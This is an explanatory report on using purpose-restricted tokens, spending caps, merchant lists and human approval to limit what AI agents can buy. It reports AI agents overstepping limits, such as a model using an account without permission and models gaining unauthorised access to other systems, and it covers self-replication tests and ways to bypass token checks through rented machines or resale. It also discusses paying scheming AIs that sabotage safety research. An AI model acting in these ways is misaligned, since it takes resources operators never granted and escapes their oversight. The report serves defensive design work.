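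An agent can also draw on other people's resources. A user who wants a favour might send it money or lend it a login. The agent may also find a credential left in a file, or use an account without permission, as OpenAI's research model did when it ran short of test tokens. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic described several cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

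The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured some of the skills involved. Its RepliBench tests (2025) cover what an AI model would need to do to copy itself across the internet, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

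Models did best at obtaining computing power and money. They had more trouble copying themselves to a new machine and keeping their access to it. The tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, and the Institute thought that models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence undetected in real conditions. Developers have released more capable models since then, so the results are better evidence of a rapid rise in ability than of what agents can do now.

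Agents may also need less skill than before, because developers keep building tools that connect agents to money. The Institute classified more than 1,000 public interfaces between AI models and financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. An operator who installs such an interface for another purpose may give an agent a way to acquire things without using its tokens.

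### Every route has to pass the token check

A token limit restricts how much of a resource an agent can acquire only if every way of getting that resource goes through the token check. Computer security specialists call this condition complete mediation, and it is the first of Zhu and Wang's assumptions. For example, if the ledger controls purchases from one GPU provider but the agent can open free accounts with another, the agent can still get as much computing as the free accounts supply.

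An operator can most easily enforce a token requirement on resources it owns. A company with its own GPUs can configure them to refuse any job that arrives without tokens, but it cannot make every cloud provider do the same. For outside resources, the operator has to restrict the agent's connections to services that either check its tokens or cannot supply anything the operator wants to limit.

An agent can use a rented machine to get around restrictions on its own computer. Suppose the operator restricts the agent's computer, and the agent then redeems 20 compute tokens for a GPU machine with open internet access. From that machine it can sign up for free accounts, look for paid work or rent more computing with what it earns, and none of those requests passes through the operator's network. The ledger accurately records a permitted purchase, but the agent can now acquire resources without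 going through the token check. The rented machine, and any machine it can create, therefore needs the same restrictions as the agent's own computer.

An operator can look for gaps by asking a trial agent with no tokens or money to obtain an hour of GPU time. If the agent succeeds, it has found a route that the token check does not cover. If it fails, a more capable agent might still find one.

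## Scrip compared with spending caps, approved lists and human approval

An operator who has closed every route to a resource except purchase must still decide how to check each purchase. Scrip is one option, but operators already use payment cards with spending limits, lists of approved merchants and people who read each request.

### One agent and one issuer

Suppose an agent cannot transfer its tokens and the operator is the only issuer. The operator could then abolish the tokens and keep a table with one row for each kind of good. If bᵢ is the budget for good i and cᵢ is what the agent has spent on it so far, the rule for each row is:

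cᵢ ≤ bᵢ

This set of separate quotas is equivalent to scrip. Scrip allows a purchase that costs x if x ≤ bᵢ − cᵢ, the agent's token balance. Quotas allow it if cᵢ + x ≤ bᵢ, which is the same condition, so both systems allow the same series of purchases. In the week-long example, the tokens amount to a $600 quota for GPU time and a $300 quota for data.

A quota also has the same weaknesses as scrip. An agent can resell GPU time bought under a quota, so the ceiling on its free spending is still M + rS. In this simple case, the protection comes from dividing the budget by purpose, and the tokens add no further protection.

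Tests of quotas are therefore the nearest thing to evidence about non-transferable scrip. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan give an agent a separate limit for each resource, such as 100,000 text tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of outside spending. A contract also sets a time limit, the tools the agent may use and the conditions for success. Reaching any limit ends the contract, so an agent cannot offset heavy use of one resource by saving on another. When several agents share a job, a conservation rule requires their total use of each resource to stay within the original budget.

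Ye and Tan ran four experiments:

- **Programming.** One agent wrote code and another tested it, on 70 problems. With a contract, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 text tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which could be due to chance.
- **Research.** Three agents worked in sequence on each of 50 topics. The budgets that the system handed out never added up to more than the total.
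- **Logic puzzles.** With more time and more reasoning, the success rate on 50 puzzles rose from 70% to 86%.
- **Crisis messages.** In 24 urgent scenarios, contracts reduced the use of text tokens by 23%. One agent without a contract got stuck checking its own work and never submitted anything.

The programming result is hard to attribute to the token cap alone, because the contract also cut the permitted rounds of revision from six to three and told the agents how much budget they had left. Average use was far below the 50,000-token cap, so the cap may have done little except stop a few runaway attempts.

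In the research experiment, one agent used 56,000 text tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can count the text tokens used by a model call only when the call ends. An agent that pays in scrip before delivery cannot overrun in this way, but the price must be known in advance, as it is for ten GPU-hours. None of the four experiments involved an agent that was trying to get around its limits.

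### What tokens can add

Tokens become more useful when several organisations are involved. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The deploying organisation has less control in each successive setting. A table of quotas works well in the first because every service can consult it. An agent that hires another company's agent may be dealing with services that cannot consult the table.

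A signed token can include the limits on its use. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes tokens that specify a purpose and a spending budget and work only for a named agent. Each service can check these limits itself. An agent that delegates part of its task can issue another token linked to its own, much as with macaroons.

However, a service that checks a token without consulting other services cannot detect whether the agent has already spent it elsewhere. The operator can prevent double spending without a shared ledger by making a different 100 of the data tokens valid at each of the three vendors. Each vendor then needs only its own list of spent tokens, and the total cannot exceed $300. But this makes the budget more rigid, because the agent can no longer use its tokens to buy a $150 licence from any vendor.

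If agents can trade tokens, they can correct a poor allocation without the operator issuing more. Suppose two agents each have 600 compute tokens and 300 data tokens. One needs 500 compute tokens and 400 data tokens, and the other needs 700 and 200. Neither can finish with its own tokens, but both can if they swap 100 compute tokens for 100 data tokens. With many agents, the operator can also see from the exchange rate which resource is scarce. But trade lets one agent collect the tokens of many, and a circulating currency brings the money-supply problems that the babysitting co-op had.

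### The case for fewer parts

A shared ledger with spending caps and approved payees can do almost everything scrip can, without tokens. The ledger can move allowances between agents, and merchants can accept ordinary money without learning a new system. Nobody has to protect a mint or run a redemption process.

Fireblocks, a company that provides wallets for digital money, already sells these controls. The agent never holds the wallet's key, so it has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. It cannot spend more than the wallet holds. The operator can also cap each payment, cap spending per hour or day, restrict the recipients, and require a person's approval above a certain amount. Fireblocks enforces these rules outside the agent's software and recommends that two people approve any change to them.

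An operator could reproduce the week-long example with three wallets. One would hold $600 and pay only the GPU provider, another would hold $300 and pay only the three data vendors, and the last would hold $100 and could pay anyone. The agent could spend the same amount at each merchant as it could with tokens.

A scrip redemption request can still describe the product, whereas the wallet's rules cover the payee and the amount. Scrip also lets the operator inspect the goods before paying the merchant, while Fireblocks warns that its blockchain payments are irreversible. However, AP2 can also restrict products, and an escrow account can also delay payment. For a single operator whose merchants accept ordinary money, the simpler system is usually better. Tokens are easier to justify when outside services cannot check the operator's ledger.

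### The same $1,000 under four regimes

The agent can spend $1,000 in total under each of these regimes. The listed goods are GPU time and dataset licences. The approved-merchant regime allows $900 of spending at the four approved merchants and $100 anywhere, to match the free cash that comes with the scrip. The table shows the most money that could go to unlisted goods.

| Regime | All checks work and nobody resells | Approved merchants supply unlisted goods | The agent resells listed goods at r = 0.6 |
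|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 cap | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cap with approved merchants | $100 | $1,000 | $640 |
| Scrip | $100 | $100 if merchants describe the goods accurately, otherwise $1,000 | $640 |
| Human approval of each purchase | $0 | $0 if the reviewer notices, otherwise $1,000 | $600 |

By this measure, scrip does better than a merchant list only when an approved merchant also sells other things and describes them accurately. Scrip also limits how much the agent can spend on each kind of good, an advantage the table does not show. With a merchant list, the agent could spend the whole $1,000 on computing and get 500 GPU-hours, but with scrip it could get at most 350, by adding its $100 in cash to its 600 compute tokens.

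How well human approval limits an agent depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these extras. Two of the extras were purchases, a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass, which about a third of people approved. At that rate, an agent that asked for $1,000 worth of small extras would get roughly $340 worth. People may be more careful with their own money than they were in a simulation.

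Another group in the same study could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extras that the system referred to them. This group's results are harder to compare with the others because Yan recruited some of its members separately. Still, an "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent makes a specific and often reasonable-sounding request, whereas with scrip the operator must decide beforehand what the tokens can buy.

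A reviewer can also miss a problem because each step looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full rows.

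Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests like this, some of them about procurement. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw a summary of the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps approved 24%, but they took about twice as long and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Volunteers who saw a plain log of the same facts approved 32.5%, so much of the improvement came from having more information in any form. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. In the running example, a summary could show that the agent has already bought more GPU time than the experiment should need.

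Reviewers may become less careful over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a central weakness, because people who see many prompts begin to approve them without reading them.

One way to reduce approval requests is to require them only for certain actions. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies a signed mandate. The mandate specifies which tool uses are allowed automatically, which need a person's confirmation and which are forbidden. It can also limit the details of a request and set a quota. The program refuses anything the mandate does not cover, and no language model takes part in the decision. An agent can pass on only a narrower mandate, so an action that needs confirmation still needs it after delegation. Mastercard's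 *Verifiable Intent* has a related purpose. It gives retailers a signed record of what a buyer authorised, which helps them decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

With Mandato, the operator could allow GPU orders up to $600 automatically and require confirmation for anything the agent buys with its $100. Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi presents a test plan but no results. The design does not settle how quotas should work under delegation, where ordinary budget code has failed. It also does not settle what happens when mandates from different organisations conflict, although signed permissions would be most useful between organisations.

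### A $50 shortage and 100 idle tokens

Scrip's main drawback is that the operator has to guess in advance how the agent should divide its budget. Suppose the experiment needs $500 of computing and $450 of data. A $1,000 cap would cover the $950 total. With scrip, the agent has 600 compute tokens, 300 data tokens and $100 in cash, so it is $50 short on data even though it has 100 compute tokens left over.

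In general, if the job needs dᵢ dollars' worth of good i, the agent can finish only if its cash covers all the shortages:

Σ max(0, dᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ M

Here the shortages add up to $150, and M is $100.

The operator can cover a shortfall from a reserve of tokens instead of giving the agent more cash, which would raise its unrestricted spending by the same amount. *Agent Contracts* suggests holding back 10% to 15% of a shared budget. If the operator cuts both grants by 10%, the agent starts with 540 compute tokens, 270 data tokens and $100. The operator keeps the other 90 tokens and can later issue them as either kind. The agent is now $80 short on data, which the reserve covers, and it still has no more than $100 of cash.

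*Agent Contracts* also returns unused budget to a common pool when an agent finishes. The return would come too late here, because the agent has to buy the data before it can run the experiment and learn how much computing is left over.

Alternatively, the operator could exchange 50 of the agent's compute tokens for data tokens. The total stays at 900, but exchange can raise the ceiling on free spending if one kind of token is easier to resell. If compute tokens resell at 0.6 and data tokens cannot be resold, the ceiling is $460. An agent that could first convert all its data tokens into compute tokens would raise it to $640. If the operator exchanges at most k tokens, the ceiling rises by at most:

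k × (higher resale rate − lower resale rate)

With a limit of 100 tokens, that amount is $60 and the ceiling is $520. Unlimited exchange would merge the two kinds of token into a single $900 budget for listed goods, removing the separate limit on computing.

A person could approve each exchange. This would take far less attention than approving every purchase, since an agent might need only one or two exchanges a week. A mistaken approval would also do less harm, because the tokens still buy only listed goods.

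### What operators have tried

Nobody appears to have published a field trial of purpose-restricted scrip as a limit on AI agents. Companies mostly use cards and wallets with spending limits, such as the Mercury cards that give each agent its own limit and spending record. These limits do not fully capture what a company has authorised. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of an agent permitted to renew a contract with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper offer from another seller, it stays within the card's limit but exceeds its authority. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments.

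*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design similar to scrip. The language model can only propose an action, and a separate program issues a signed token for that exact action. The token has an expiry date and a limit on the reserve needed to cover the action's risk. If circumstances change before the agent uses the token, it no longer works. Such a token is much narrower than a compute token, which the agent can spend on any GPU job.

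A useful field trial would give similar agents the same jobs under each of the four controls, then compare how much spending went to unlisted goods and how many jobs the agents failed to finish. It would need to include jobs whose costs the operator had misjudged, because scrip is most likely to stop those.

### Scrip as pay

An operator could also pay an AI in scrip to spend for its own purposes. Some AI safety researchers want to make deals with AIs that may be misaligned, or have goals their developers did not intend. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a developer offers such an AI a donation to a foundation that represents its interests. In return, the AI might reveal its misalignment or stop sabotaging safety research. The AI could spend the money on anything that was not harmful, but most of it would stay invested until people could judge whether the AI had kept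 its side of the deal. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests offering $1 billion for convincing evidence of misalignment and checking that the spending does not make an AI takeover more likely.

These proposals allow everything except harmful uses, while scrip allows only the uses on a list. A list is easier to enforce because nobody has to work out what an AI might do with each thing it buys. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) would not give AIs control over large resources until the world is much safer from such risks, but would happily donate $100 to a charity at an AI model's request. Another participant in the same discussion could imagine a list of approved uses for earlier payments but thought it would be risky.

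How well the list limits an AI depends on which goods are on it. Both Redwood Research and *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* mention computing power as something an AI might want, but general computing time is one of the easiest goods to turn into something else. A donation the developer sends directly to a charity is safer because the AI receives nothing it could resell or use.

Whether the AI would value such pay depends on what it wants. In Southworth's model, a restriction does not make a holder worse off if they would have bought the listed good anyway. An AI that cared about animals might value a voucher for an animal charity as highly as cash, but one that wanted something else would value the voucher only for what it could get by selling it, so it would have the strongest reason to look for a buyer.

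The AI also has to believe that the developer will pay. If it sees a 50% chance of payment and values each dollar of scrip at 40 cents, a $1,000 voucher is worth $200 to it, compared with $500 for the same offer in cash. Redwood Research regards making credible promises as the main obstacle to these deals, and scrip could make the problem worse. An operator that can cancel tokens, let them expire or shorten the list of eligible goods has good control over an allowance, but an AI has little reason to trust such tokens as pay. They would be more credible if an independent foundation issued them and could not cancel them.

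Restricted pay may also discourage an AI from negotiating at all, because each choice from a list of goods reveals something about its goals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests converting offers into amounts of money, so that an AI can bargain without revealing its goals.

There is very little evidence about what current models would accept. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes two attempts to elicit such preferences from Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model said it had none and rejected both options. In the other, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with another $5 if it completed its task, saying this seemed like the right thing to do. Neither answer shows that the model would change its behaviour in return for payment.

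Developers might be able to train AIs to value modest payments. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the training worked, even a misaligned AI might prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt at rebellion. Scrip could provide that payment only if the AI wanted something the scrip could buy and trusted the issuer to honour the scrip.
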